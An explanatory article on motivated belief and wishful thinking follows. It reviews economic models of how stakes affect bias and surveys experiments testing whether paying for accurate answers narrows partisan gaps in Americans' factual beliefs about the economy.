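# Accuracy payments and personal stakes as limits on motivated belief

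## What is motivated belief, and how can a payment test for it?

A motivated belief is shaped by what its holder wants to be true as well as by the evidence. Wishful thinking is motivated belief about uncertain outcomes. A person judges an event more likely because she wants it, or less likely because she fears it. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have looked for both in voters' views of the economy, people's estimates of their own ability and many kinds of forecasts. Researchers cannot observe beliefs directly, only what people say and do, and people sometimes say things for reasons other than believing them. One common test is to pay people for being right and see whether their answers change.

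In 1988, at the end of Republican Ronald Reagan's second term as US president, the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, asked people whether unemployment was better or worse than in 1980. The rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports that only about 30% of strong Democrats said unemployment had improved, compared with more than 80% of strong Republicans. A partisan gap is a difference like this between the average answers of two parties' supporters to the same factual question.

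Now suppose the interviewer offers her a dollar for the right figure. If the offer changes her answer, her earlier answer depended on having no money at stake. Prior and colleagues made roughly this offer to a national sample in the autumn of 2004, when the Republican George W. Bush was president. They asked five questions about the economy, including one about the current unemployment rate, and paid a randomly chosen part of the sample a dollar for each correct answer. The rest were paid nothing for their answers. Prior and colleagues report in their appendix that everyone first read that many people do not know the answers and that a guess was welcome. Each person answered only once, so the study compares two groups that differ only by chance and by the dollar. If the same voter were asked twice, a change in her answer would be harder to interpret, because she could take the offer as a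 hint that her first answer was wrong.

### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

A partisan gap can arise without motivated belief. The Democrat of 1988 may have spent eight years hearing from people she trusted that the economy was in poor shape, in which case her answer was a reasonable inference. Critics in the 1970s raised this objection against the whole field, arguing that people might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. Kunda (*The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, 1990) thought the dispute had lasted so long because few researchers had asked how a wish could influence reasoning.

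Kunda distinguishes two goals. A person with an accuracy goal wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular conclusion. She argues that either goal influences which memories people search for and which rules of inference they apply. People with an accuracy goal use the methods they think most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use those most likely to produce the conclusion they want. For example, someone who hopes to do well at university recalls past successes more readily than failures, and may work out a theory of why her personality suits academic work. She does not notice that she could have built the opposite case from other things she knows.

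People cannot believe whatever they like. They try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and when they can't, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. Motivated belief in this sense requires evidence that leaves room for more than one conclusion.

Paying for correct answers seems a natural way to strengthen the accuracy goal. Kunda reviewed much evidence that this goal makes people more careful. For instance, subjects who expected to have to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions, and less on ethnic stereotypes when grading essays. But the subjects in those experiments had no reason to prefer one conclusion to another, so the results don't show what happens when the accuracy goal conflicts with the wish to reach a particular conclusion, as it does for a partisan offered money for a correct answer. The psychologist Philip Tetlock also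 found that telling people they would have to justify their judgments reduced bias only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Surveys offer payment when they ask the question, long after the voter took in or ignored the economic news.

Trying harder helps only when people have a better method available and recognise it as better. In one experiment that Kunda describes, subjects who expected to justify their predictions about a person gave more weight to irrelevant details than other subjects did, apparently because they thought about the details more.

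### Four meanings of "stakes"

The claim that people judge accurately once the stakes are high enough is ambiguous, because "stakes" can mean at least four things. A couple planning an outdoor wedding will face all four.

- **Accuracy incentive.** A friend promises the couple ten dollars if they correctly predict whether it will rain. This is a payment that depends on how close an answer or forecast is to the truth.
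- **Outcome stake.** Rain would spoil the day whatever the couple had predicted. An outcome stake is what a person gains or loses from the event itself, regardless of what he or she believes about it.
- **Decision stake.** The couple must decide whether to hire a marquee. If they persuade themselves that the day will be dry, save the money and watch their guests get soaked, they lose by acting on a false belief.
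- **Ground-truth feedback.** The day comes, and it rains or it doesn't. This is information about what actually happened that the believer cannot choose or alter. Strictly speaking it is no stake at all, but people often have it in mind when they say that reality will catch up with someone. The couple could have avoided reading the forecast. They can't avoid noticing the rain.

These do not all have the same effect. An outcome stake gives the couple something to wish for, so a larger one could plausibly make their forecast worse, whereas an accuracy incentive is meant to improve it. The experimenters in Kunda's review typically strengthened the accuracy goal by making a wrong judgment more consequential while leaving every possible conclusion as attractive as before. A wedding clearly fails that condition. The voter with her unemployment figure is at another extreme, since being wrong about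 it has almost no consequences for her until she is offered the dollar.

The categories can also be hard to separate. If the friend's offer were large, the couple might predict rain because the winnings would partly make up for a ruined afternoon. Their stated forecast would then serve as insurance and be a poor guide to what they expected.

### Paying for a probability

When a researcher pays people a dollar for the right figure, each person gives one answer, which doesn't show how confident they are in it. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, define a belief as a probability distribution over a set of statements of which exactly one is true. By that definition, a person who puts 51% on "unemployment rose" and a person who puts 90% on it both believe that it rose, but the second is more confident. To reward people for stating probabilities, researchers use a scoring rule,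 a formula that sets the payment based on the stated probability and whether the statement turns out to be true.

The best-known version is the quadratic scoring rule. With a top prize of ten dollars it reads:

pay in dollars = 10 × (1 − (outcome − stated probability)²)

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone might really believe that an event has a 50% chance.

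| Stated probability | Pay if it happens | Pay if it doesn't | Average pay at a true belief of 50% | Cost of the distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 8.40 | 6.40 | 7.40 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 9.10 | 5.10 | 7.10 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 9.60 | 3.60 | 6.60 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 2.50 |

Under this rule, a person earns the most on average by stating her true belief, whatever that belief is. If she believes the probability is *p* and states *q*, her average pay is 10 × (1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²). Only the last term depends on what she states, and it lowers her pay unless *q* equals *p*.

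But the same term makes small distortions cost almost nothing. Overstating by 0.3 costs 90 cents, but overstating by 0.1 costs only ten. Anyone who gets more than ten cents' worth of satisfaction from saying 60% instead of 50% does better by saying it. With a top prize of a hundred dollars, the same overstatement would cost a dollar, but the curve would still be flat around the truth, and some smaller overstatement would still cost ten cents. So when a modest bias survives payment under a quadratic rule, it may be sincere, or the penalty may have been too small to make people give it up.

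### What a changed answer shows

If researchers randomly choose who is offered payment for accuracy, and that group answers differently from the unpaid group, then the offer changed the answers. Someone who only reports a settled conviction should give the same answer with or without the offer.

It is much harder to tell what the payment changed. Prior and colleagues say an answer depends on four things: the information a person has in memory, how much of it she retrieves, the inferences she draws on the spot, and her willingness to report the result faithfully. Their 2004 survey had a limit of 60 seconds per question, which left little time for looking things up, so the dollar could hardly add to what people knew, but it could affect the other three. The voter may have known the truth all along and said something else (misreporting), or she may have reasoned her way to a convenient answer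 (congenial inference) and reasoned more carefully when paid. These look identical in the totals. The paid answer may not be her belief either. A voter who thinks the government manipulates the unemployment figures can give the official rate to earn the dollar without believing it.

An answer that doesn't change when people are paid for accuracy is also ambiguous. Bullock and Lenz imagine someone who is asked how inflation changed under Reagan and can recall only that he was a Republican. A Republican may then guess that inflation fell, and a Democrat that it rose, because Reagan's party is the only clue they have. Paying them for accuracy gives neither a reason to change their best guess. The gap between their answers would remain, but it wouldn't show how strongly either of them wanted their answer to be true.

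### When the payment itself distorts the answer

Using payments to test for motivated belief assumes that people respond to a payment rule as its designers intended. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this assumption in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, in a setting where the correct answer was on the screen and people had no political views or self-image to protect.

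They used the binarized scoring rule, a refinement of the quadratic rule. Under the plain quadratic rule, a cautious person who believes an event is 80% likely may state a number closer to 50%, because answering 50% guarantees 7.50 dollars. Under the binarized rule, her answer instead determines her chance of winning a fixed prize, here eight dollars. Answering 80% gives her a 96% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't, while answering 50% gives her a 75% chance either way. In theory, anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should then state her true belief, however she feels about risk.

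Students at the University of Pittsburgh, about 60 to a group, read the probability that a random draw would select a red urn rather than a blue one, say eight in ten, and then had to state that probability. Every group read that an accurate answer would give them the best chance of winning. One group could also see the exact chances of winning for each answer they considered. In that group, 41.5% of answers differed from the probability they had read, compared with 21.7% among students who did not see those chances.

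Explaining the incentives roughly doubled the rate of false answers, and when the true probability wasn't 50%, most of the extra errors were towards the middle. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80% but says 70% lowers her chance of winning by five points if the urn is red and raises it by fifteen if it is blue. Her overall chance falls from 84% to 83% because blue is much less likely, but the lower answer can still look attractive. One participant who stuck at 50% explained that "you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways." Another group of students started without the payoff figures but saw after each round what chances their answers had earned. Their rate of false answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Under the plain quadratic rule, too, false answers were more common when students saw the payoffs (39.2%) than when they didn't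 (25.6%).

In a further experiment by Danz and colleagues, students competed at adding numbers and then stated their chances of having come first in a group of four. When the payoffs were hidden, men put their chances about 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. When the payoffs were shown, the difference was 4 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The samples were small, at around 70 people each, but a pull towards the middle would narrow the gap in this way. A reader who saw only the second result might conclude that the men were not especially overconfident, or that clear incentives had corrected their overconfidence. This is a problem for research on motivated belief because the same pull could shrink a partisan gap without making any partisans more honest or better informed.

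In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular methods for eliciting beliefs share this defect. Their 2022 paper includes a partial remedy, which is to describe the payment procedure in words and leave out the numbers. This reduced false answers to 24.5%. They are uneasy about it because it is strange for an incentive to work best when people don't understand it. They also suggest asking for less information, for instance by having people name the event they think most likely and paying them if they are right. Prior and colleagues' payment of a dollar for each correct answer is close to that design. It prevents people from hedging between outcomes, but it doesn't measure their confidence.

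## In theory, should higher stakes make beliefs more accurate?

Economists' models of motivated belief differ on whether people should hold more accurate beliefs when they have more at stake, even assuming that everyone understands a payment rule and responds to it as its designers intended. In most of the models, a pleasant belief has a drawback, because it leads to worse decisions or because fooling oneself takes effort. In one model, people don't choose their beliefs at all, so increasing that drawback has no effect.

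### Optimism as a trade-off

Anticipatory utility is the pleasure or dread that a person feels now from expecting a future event. Someone who expects a comfortable retirement, for example, can enjoy the thought of it for decades. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, based a theory of optimism on anticipatory utility. In their simplest case, a woman invests her money in one period and spends the proceeds in the next. Her well-being is the average of the happiness she expects, given her own beliefs, and the happiness she will get on average, given the true probabilities. Brunnermeier and Parker work out which beliefs would maximize her well-being.

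Unless the risky investment has the same expected return as a safe one, the best beliefs for the investor are never the true ones. Suppose she starts with accurate beliefs and the portfolio that suits them. A little optimism gives her more to look forward to, and this pleasure grows in proportion to the distortion. It also leads her to invest slightly too much, but the resulting loss grows roughly with the square of the distortion, as it does under the quadratic scoring rule. When the distortion is small enough, the pleasure outweighs the loss, so a small amount of optimism always leaves her better off.

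Motivated belief has limits. A woman can believe that she will win the lottery only if she has bought a ticket. She must also act on what she believes, so she can't enjoy the prospect of wealth while saving as if she will be poor.

Larger stakes can make a person's beliefs more realistic. Brunnermeier and Parker consider a worker with an uncertain income who can swap it for a guaranteed income of the same average value. If her income varies little, she does best to stay optimistic and refuse the swap. If it varies a great deal, refusing would expose her to too much risk, and the best beliefs are realistic enough to make her accept. She is then less happy early in life because she thinks about what could go wrong.

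In the worker's case, the decision stake grows. A larger outcome stake can have the opposite effect, because a bigger prize is more enjoyable to expect. Brunnermeier and Parker show that people in their model will buy a gamble that loses money on average if it offers a small enough chance of a large enough win. Risking one's own money doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In one of their examples, identical investors trade an asset that has a 75% chance of doing well. When the market settles, 78% of them overestimate that chance at 82% and buy, while the other 22% underestimate it at 38% and bet against the asset.

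### Where being wrong is cheap

The economist Bryan Caplan applies a similar idea to politics and calls it "rational irrationality". In an article for History News Network, he compares irrationality to pears because people want less of it when its material price rises. In the abstract of a 1999 paper, quoted in Reason's *Rational Irrationality*, he argues that mistakes about politics and religion have almost no consequences for the person who makes them.

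Suppose a voter favours a policy that would cost her $1,000 a year, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. On average, her vote costs her a hundredth of a cent, so even slight pleasure in believing the policy is good outweighs the cost. A similar mistake about her own job or a house she was buying would cost her the full amount. Caplan can therefore explain why the same person reasons carefully at work and carelessly at the polls without assuming she is unusually foolish.

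But if voters lose nothing by being wrong, it is unclear why their errors stay moderate. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in the blog post *Myth of the Rational Academic*, asked what in Caplan's theory prevents voters from "satiating in irrationality". He noted that many people believe in astrology but few demand that their leaders use it. In *Priors and Desires*, Mayraz (2011) similarly objects that Brunnermeier and Parker's model implies extreme optimism when a belief affects no decision and no optimism when decisions matter enormously. Brunnermeier and Parker had suggested adding a penalty for beliefs that stray far from reality, which would keep people roughly sensible even when their errors have no consequences.

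### Beliefs that are useful

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole describe a different benefit. An overconfident person may work harder and more easily convince others of her ability. *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2013) explains that in such models people deceive themselves by selectively forgetting their failures and remembering their successes. Bénabou's *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs* combines these motives with anticipatory utility in a single model.

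Raising the stakes of a decision can push beliefs towards accuracy or away from it, depending on the decision. Suppose a student with weak willpower has a 50% chance of finishing a thesis. The thesis is worth attempting at those odds, but she would give up if she knew them. If she believes her chance is 70%, she carries on. Because this false belief improves her decision, making the thesis more important wouldn't necessarily give her a reason to correct it. But the same overconfidence would hurt her if it led her to choose an impossible topic, and higher stakes could then give her a reason to be more accurate.

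Selective memory also means that the timing of an accuracy payment matters. If the student has already forgotten her bad marks, paying her to estimate her ability accurately can't make her remember them. The payment could work only if she knew about it while she was still forming her memories. Tetlock found that accountability reduced bias only when people learned of it before seeing the evidence, which fits this pattern, although his subjects were not protecting their self-image.

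### A cost of fooling oneself

Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, put a mental cost at the centre of their model. An earlier version describes it as what people pay for "fooling themselves". The cost depends on how far a person's belief is from that of an unbiased expert. Caplin and Leahy measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily evidence could tell two sets of probabilities apart. A belief that experience would quickly contradict is expensive, and a belief that fits most of the evidence is cheap. The person chooses the probabilities that give her the most anticipatory utility after she has paid this cost:

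chosen probability ∝ expert's probability × exp(θ × payoff)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. θ (theta) measures how easily she can distort her beliefs. If there are two outcomes and θ times the difference in their payoffs is 2, she gives the good outcome an 88% chance when an expert would give it 50%. An expert's 10% becomes 45% and 1% becomes 7%, but 0% stays at 0%. So even a person who loses nothing by acting on a false belief can't believe whatever she likes, which answers Cowen's question.

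Caplin and Leahy describe someone who can do an unpleasant task today, which lowers her utility by 1, or delay it. Delaying lowers her utility by 0.5 if she is free tomorrow, and by 2 if she is busy and has to do the task later. The two are equally likely, so delay lowers her utility by 1.25 on average and she should act today. But with θ equal to 1 in their model, she puts her chance of being free at 82%, expects delay to lower her utility by only 0.77, and delays.

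If all the costs double, her estimate of the chance that she will be free rises from 82% to 95% by the same formula. Her belief is now further from the truth, even though her mistake costs twice as much. This happens because she wants the good outcome more but gives no weight to the damage that a false belief will do later. Caplin and Leahy acknowledge that they leave this damage out and suggest adding it to the model.

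Accuracy payments don't help much in their model either. A person who gains only by naming the right answer chooses the one the evidence supports, but she becomes overconfident in it because she now wants to be right. If she also hopes that one of two answers is true, and the prize is added to whatever else she gains, the size of the prize doesn't affect which answer she chooses. She would give the same answer for a hundred-dollar prize as for a one-dollar prize, but with more confidence.

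### When nobody chooses the belief

Mayraz had earlier arrived at a formula with the same mathematical form. He starts from a different idea, though. In his account people don't weigh the pleasure of a belief against anything. Their sense of what they want leaks into their sense of what is likely, before they consider any decision. The formula is:

perceived probability ∝ disinterested probability × exp(ψ × payoff)

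The disinterested probability is what the person would believe if she didn't care about the outcome. ψ (psi) is positive for an optimist, negative for a pessimist and zero for a realist. An optimist behaves as if her own gain were evidence about the world, without being aware of it.

The payoffs that bias a person's beliefs are the ones she already has when she faces the question. A wheat farmer gains from high prices, so she forecasts them too high. A bonus for an accurate forecast gives her a reason to report her best estimate, but it doesn't change what she wants the price to be, so her best estimate stays as biased as before. In Mayraz's 2013 experiment, a larger accuracy bonus did not reduce the bias, which is consistent with this account.

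A decision can even create a new bias. Mayraz gives the example of an investor who starts with no stake in a risky asset and correctly estimates its chance of success at 60%. Given the preferences he assumes, she invests 20% of her wealth, and she now has a reason to want the asset to succeed. With ψ equal to 1, her estimate rises to 69% even though she has learned nothing new about the asset, and she would increase her investment to 38% if given the opportunity.

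Mayraz notes that, by the same reasoning, a harsher punishment can sometimes deter crime less. A longer sentence gives an optimistic criminal more reason to hope he will escape, so he underestimates his chance of getting caught by a wider margin. Suppose the true chance is 50%, ψ is 1 and the penalty is 1. Under the formula, he thinks the chance is 27%. If the penalty doubles, he thinks it is 12%, and the penalty he expects on average falls from 0.27 to 0.24. Making punishment more likely avoids this problem because it doesn't change how much he wants to escape.

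High stakes can still improve beliefs in his model if they lead people to look for information. When a person's uncertainty follows a bell curve and her payoff rises steadily with the outcome, her bias equals ψ times the strength of her stake times the variance of the curve. Doubling the stake therefore doubles the bias, and halving the width of the curve cuts it to a quarter. A patient with a serious diagnosis might become more realistic by getting a second opinion, but if the doctors know little, the higher stakes only make her more biased.

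### A worked illustration

A simple formula shows why it matters which stakes rise. It is an illustration and not any of these authors' models. A woman has applied for a job and has a 50% chance of getting it. She overstates that chance by an amount *d*. Hoping for the job brings her a pleasure of *a·s·d*, where *s* is her outcome stake and *a* is how much she enjoys looking forward to things. The overstatement costs her (*k* + *c*)·*d*², where *k* is the accuracy incentive and *c* is the mental cost. Her net benefit is

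*a·s·d* − (*k* + *c*)·*d*²

and it is highest when

*d* = *a·s* / (2(*k* + *c*)).

Let *a* be 0.1 and *c* be 2.

| Situation | *s* | *k* | *d* | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy payment | 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Accuracy payment | 10 | 3 | 0.10 | 60% |
| Both stakes ten times larger | 100 | 30 | about 0.16 | about 66% |

The payment reduces her overstatement by more than half. But when the job also becomes ten times more important to her, the overstatement grows again, even though each error now harms her far more. Raising both stakes further doesn't bring it back down, and it levels off at about 0.17. The mental burden stays the same, so it restrains her less as everything else grows.

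A decision stake could enter the formula in the same place as *k*. Someone who might turn down other offers because she expects this one loses by overstating her chances. In ordinary life, such losses often rise with hope, because mistakes do the most harm when they concern the jobs, houses and treatments people most want. An experimenter can raise *k* without raising hope, so even if an accuracy payment makes beliefs more accurate, that doesn't show that people become realistic whenever something matters to them.

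In a version closer to Mayraz's account, *d* would depend on *s* and not on *k*. If *d* were 0.025 × *s*, for example, she would say 75% with or without the payment. These accounts are hard to tell apart using small payments. If *k* is only 0.1, *d* falls from 0.25 to 0.24 under the cost-benefit formula, a change most experiments would miss. A large payment that leaves the bias unchanged is much harder to reconcile with the cost-benefit account, at least if people understand the payment.

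### Would people have to know the truth already?

The main objection to the cost-benefit models is that a person seems to need to know the truth to depart from it by the right amount. To decide that believing her chance is 75% would do her more good than harm, the job applicant must know that it is really 50%. If she knows that, it is hard to see how she could also believe it is 75%.

Caplin and Leahy raise a version of this objection against Brunnermeier and Parker. They describe the person in that model as having divided selves, because she uses the true probabilities to choose her beliefs and the chosen beliefs to make every other decision. Brunnermeier and Parker keep the two apart by fixing her beliefs once, before she makes any decisions, which Caplin and Leahy call an ingenious solution. But it means she can't choose new beliefs when her circumstances change. Caplin and Leahy also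 suggest imagining parents who choose beliefs for their children, in which case there really would be two selves.

Brunnermeier and Parker reply that the calculation is hard-wired and subconscious, and that the person is unaware her beliefs may be biased. They also suggest how the process could work without anyone knowing the truth. People first approach a problem with too much optimism, then think harder about it when a mistake would have serious consequences. Someone may assume that a paper will be easy to write until a colleague asks her to present it next week. To start thinking harder, she only needs to know that she would regret being wrong about how long it will take.

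Caplan gives a similar answer in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. People keep a "lookout" for questions on which a false belief would seriously harm them, and on other emotional questions they believe whatever feels best. This demands much less than knowing the right answer to every question, but people still need to recognise when an error would be harmful, and wishes can interfere with that too. A man who wants to believe a mole is harmless also wants to believe he has nothing to look out for. In politics, Caplan's account requires voters to sense how little their votes count, yet people who refuse to "waste" a vote on a minor party seem to think their votes matter.

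Caplin and Leahy avoid part of the problem by using the expert's opinion only to determine how hard a belief is to hold. A person can know what the experts think and still believe they are wrong, as experts often are. In another version of their model, she distorts her reading of each new piece of evidence and then updates her beliefs correctly from that reading, so her reasoning seems sound to her. The objection doesn't apply to Mayraz's model, because nobody in it chooses a belief, but it doesn't explain why desire should affect judgment in this way.

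The table below shows what each model implies when one kind of stake rises and the available evidence stays the same. The entries for Bénabou and Tirole, and Caplan's entry for outcome stakes, are inferences from the logic of their accounts.

| Model | Accuracy payment | Larger outcome stake | Larger decision stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunnermeier and Parker | Bias shrinks | Bias grows | Bias shrinks |
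| Caplan | Bias shrinks | Bias grows if the belief becomes more comforting | Bias shrinks |
| Bénabou and Tirole | Bias shrinks if the payment comes early enough and outweighs the belief's usefulness | Bias can grow if success needs more motivation | Bias shrinks if it harms the decision, but can grow if it helps |
| Caplin and Leahy | Answer stays the same, confidence in it grows | Bias grows | No correction, and bias can grow |
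| Mayraz | No effect | Bias grows | No effect unless the person seeks more information |

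## Do partisan gaps shrink when people are paid for correct answers?

Caplan's theory implies that paying people to be right will reduce motivated belief, and Mayraz's implies that it won't. Political scientists have tested the effect of payment on partisan gaps in the United States since 2004. Payment usually narrows the gaps, by about a third on average, but the results range from a reduction of more than half to no detectable change.

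### The first experiments

In 2004, 618 people completed the survey in which Prior and colleagues offered a dollar for each correct answer about the economy. They surveyed another 1,511 in the spring of 2008, when Bush was still president. Both samples came from a panel that approximates a random sample of American adults. Both surveys asked about unemployment, the federal debt, health insurance and the estate tax. The 2004 survey also asked about poverty, and the 2008 survey about the price of gas.

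Prior and colleagues scored each answer as correct, a congenial error or an uncongenial error. A congenial error favors the respondent's party. Under Bush, a Republican made one by underestimating unemployment and a Democrat by overestimating it. They measured bias as the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial ones. Mistakes shared by both parties largely cancel out, because if everyone overestimates unemployment, the Democrats' errors count as congenial and the Republicans' as uncongenial.

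Across the two surveys, 39.6% of unpaid answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial errors, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Payment cut the bias almost in half, to 6.1 points. Correct answers rose from 32.3% to 36.5%.

In 2008 Prior and colleagues also tested whether money was necessary. They offered a third of the respondents two dollars per correct answer and gave another third a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important to the researchers. Bias was 9.9 points among people who got neither, 3.8 points with the money and 3.4 points with the message.

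A free message reduced bias as much as the money did, but apparently in a different way. The share of correct answers barely changed, from 33.2% to 33.5%, while uncongenial errors rose from 28.4% to 31.6%. Some people seem to have moved away from answers that favored their party without becoming more accurate. This shows up as less bias when uncongenial errors are subtracted from congenial ones.

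These figures are imprecise. The 5.4-point fall across the two surveys has a standard error of 2.6, so the true fall could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to almost the whole bias. The groups used to compare money with the message had only 200 to 250 people each, so a sizeable difference between the two could have gone unnoticed. The figures also leave out the half of the 2008 sample whose questions mentioned President Bush. For them, the money and the message had about half the effect, although that difference may be due to chance.

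The money and the message both reduced bias among people who knew a lot about politics, but neither made any difference among people who knew little. Earlier researchers had been puzzled that well-informed people gave more partisan answers than poorly informed people. The money and the message eliminated this pattern.

Someone who doesn't know the unemployment rate can't report it, however much they are paid. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues designed the experiments in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) around this problem. The details here follow the 2013 working paper version.

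Bullock and colleagues ran their first experiment in an internet survey in October 2008, with 419 Democrats and Republicans. They told some participants that each correct answer would enter them in a draw for a $200 gift certificate, which they estimate made a correct answer worth about 17 cents. They placed all answers on a scale from the most Republican to the most Democratic and compared the parties' averages. The averages were 11.8% of the scale apart without the draw and 5.3% apart with it, a fall of 55%.

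People had 20 seconds per question, and two of the questions, including one on when Bangladesh became independent, were obscure enough that a sudden improvement would have revealed cheating. The draw did not noticeably improve answers to either. A smaller worry is that the 55% excludes two other questions on which unpaid Democrats and Republicans did not clearly differ. Choosing questions this way can exaggerate the effect of payment, because chance will have widened the unpaid gap on some of those that remain. The exaggeration is probably slight, since eight of the ten political questions were included.

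For a second experiment, in 2012, Bullock and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the answers of 795 Democrats and Republicans. Everyone answered by moving a slider that covered a fifth of the scale, and an answer was correct if the slider overlapped the true figure. The payment for a correct answer varied at random from ten cents to a dollar. Paying people reduced the partisan gap by 60%, from 14.5% of the scale to 5.8%.

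Another group was paid for correct answers and could also choose "don't know" for between a fifth and a third as much money. In this group the partisan gap was 2.8% of the scale, about 80% smaller than without payment. On the question of how unemployment had changed under Bush, these averages correspond to a gap between Democrats and Republicans of about 0.9 percentage points without payment, 0.4 points with payment for correct answers, and 0.2 points with payment for "don't know" as well.

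### Why paying for "don't know" matters

Suppose a Democrat would get ten cents' worth of pleasure from giving the answer that suits her party, and she can earn a dollar by being correct. If she has no idea what the correct answer is, the slider has a one in five chance of covering it wherever she puts it. Each position therefore earns her 20 cents on average, and the added pleasure makes the Democratic end worth 30. Raising the payment to ten dollars doesn't change her choice, because every position then earns two dollars on average and the Democratic end is still worth ten cents more. But if a correct answer pays a dollar and "don't know" pays 33 cents, she does better to say she doesn't know.

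This simplified version of the paper's model leaves out the satisfaction of answering honestly. It explains how a partisan gap can remain when people are paid for correct answers, even if Democrats and Republicans are equally unsure.

Many participants in the experiment apparently did not know the correct answers. When they could earn money for "don't know", they chose it 48% of the time, even though a correct answer paid three to five times as much. Bullock and colleagues conclude that Americans know little about politics but often recognise this.

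The 80% figure depends partly on how Bullock and colleagues scored "don't know" answers. They gave Democrats and Republicans who chose this answer the same position on the scale, reasoning that a person who admits ignorance has passed up a chance to support her party. But this means every "don't know" narrows the gap automatically. Moving a random 48% of answers to a shared position would reduce a gap of 5.8% of the scale to 3.0%, very close to the 2.8% they found. The people who still gave an answer were therefore probably about as divided as the group that could earn money only by being correct. Someone who takes 33 cents for "don't know" may also have a hunch that favours her party, which this scoring hides.

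Payment also made factual answers weaker predictors of vote choice. In the 2008 experiment, unpaid people whose answers were one standard deviation more Democratic were 22 percentage points more likely to plan to vote for Barack Obama. When correct answers could win the gift certificate, the difference was 13 points. Researchers who use ordinary surveys to estimate how much the economy influences voters may therefore overstate its influence, because some answers express party loyalty.

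### Forty-four studies together

A reanalysis has since combined 44 American studies from 25 articles and preprints, with 242 questions and about 71,000 respondents. It uses each person's answer to each question, whereas an ordinary meta-analysis averages the effects reported in each study. The researchers could therefore score all the studies in the same way and compare groups of people that the original papers didn't report on separately.

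The scale for each answer runs from 0, the most Democratic response, to 1, the most Republican. Within each study, a regression estimates how much smaller the partisan gap was among treated participants than among untreated ones. A random-effects average then combines these estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones while allowing the true effect to differ between studies.

The treatments include more than payment. In some studies, researchers asked people to be honest or accurate. In others, they let people express a related opinion first, in case people would otherwise use the factual question to express it. Some researchers used list experiments, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones.

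Across all methods, the average partisan gap fell from about 19% of the scale to about 14%, a reduction of a quarter. The 23 treatments that paid for correct answers reduced it by more, an average of about 6% of the scale, or a third of the gap. Asking people to be honest and letting them express an opinion first each reduced it by about 2% of the scale. List experiments had no detectable effect.

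When Democrats' answers to a question fall near one end of the scale, Republicans' answers usually do also. Over the 242 questions, the correlation between the average Democratic and Republican answers was 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the gap, since it would be 1 even if Republicans answered exactly 0.19 higher on every question.

### Were the early effects unusually large?

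The reductions of 55% and 60% are much closer to the reduction of a third when the results are measured in points, with one point equal to 1% of the scale.

| Experiments | Gap or bias without payment | With payment | Fall in points | Fall in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 and 2008 surveys, one or two dollars per answer | 11.5 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 47% |
| 2008 survey, gift certificate draw | 11.8 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 55% |
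| 2012 slider experiment, up to one dollar per answer | 14.5 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 60% |
| 23 payment treatments combined | about 18 | about 12 | about 6 | about 33% |

The top row uses Prior and colleagues' measure of congenial errors, which tends to give results close to those from measuring the difference between the parties. The unpaid gap in the bottom row is the average fall in the gap divided by the share of the unpaid gap that this fall represents.

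Payment narrowed the partisan gap by about as many points in the first experiments as in the larger collection that includes them. The gaps in the first experiments were smaller to begin with, so a similar reduction was a larger percentage. The average reduction of a quarter is even lower because it also includes methods weaker than payment. The 80% figure isn't comparable because it comes from a design that let people earn money by declining to answer.

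The combined data also suggest that the true effect of payment lies between about 2 and 10 points of the scale in most of the payment studies. An experiment with a few hundred people can easily miss an effect at the lower end of that range, so a null result doesn't necessarily mean that payment had no effect.

It is less clear whether money works better than a request. On average, payment had about three times the effect of requests and pledges, but different researchers tested the two approaches on different questions. Three experiments randomly assigned people to either payment or a request. Payment was substantially more effective in one and no more effective in the other two, including Prior and colleagues' 2008 survey. Money may also narrow gaps for an irrelevant reason, by tempting people to look up the answers.

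The treatments had similar effects on most groups. They reduced the gap by 21% among strong partisans and 17% among people who only leaned towards a party, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither education nor how researchers recruited their samples made a clear difference. The main exception was race, as white respondents' tendency to give congenial answers fell by almost a third, while Black respondents' fell by less than a tenth.

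The evidence that people give more partisan answers than they believe is strongest for subjects such as the economy, guns and immigration, and among the weakest for COVID-19. But 29 of the 44 studies covered only one topic, so these differences may be due to methods, samples or years rather than the topics themselves.

### Where payment did little

People can often check their party's line on unemployment against what they have read or experienced, but they have less to go on when a claim is new to them. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) asked 1,344 American liberals and conservatives to judge 20 politically sensitive statements. Each statement either agreed with or contradicted social science findings that only experts would know. Paying people for correct answers left 66% to 78% of the partisan gap in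 place, even when the stakes were higher than in earlier studies.

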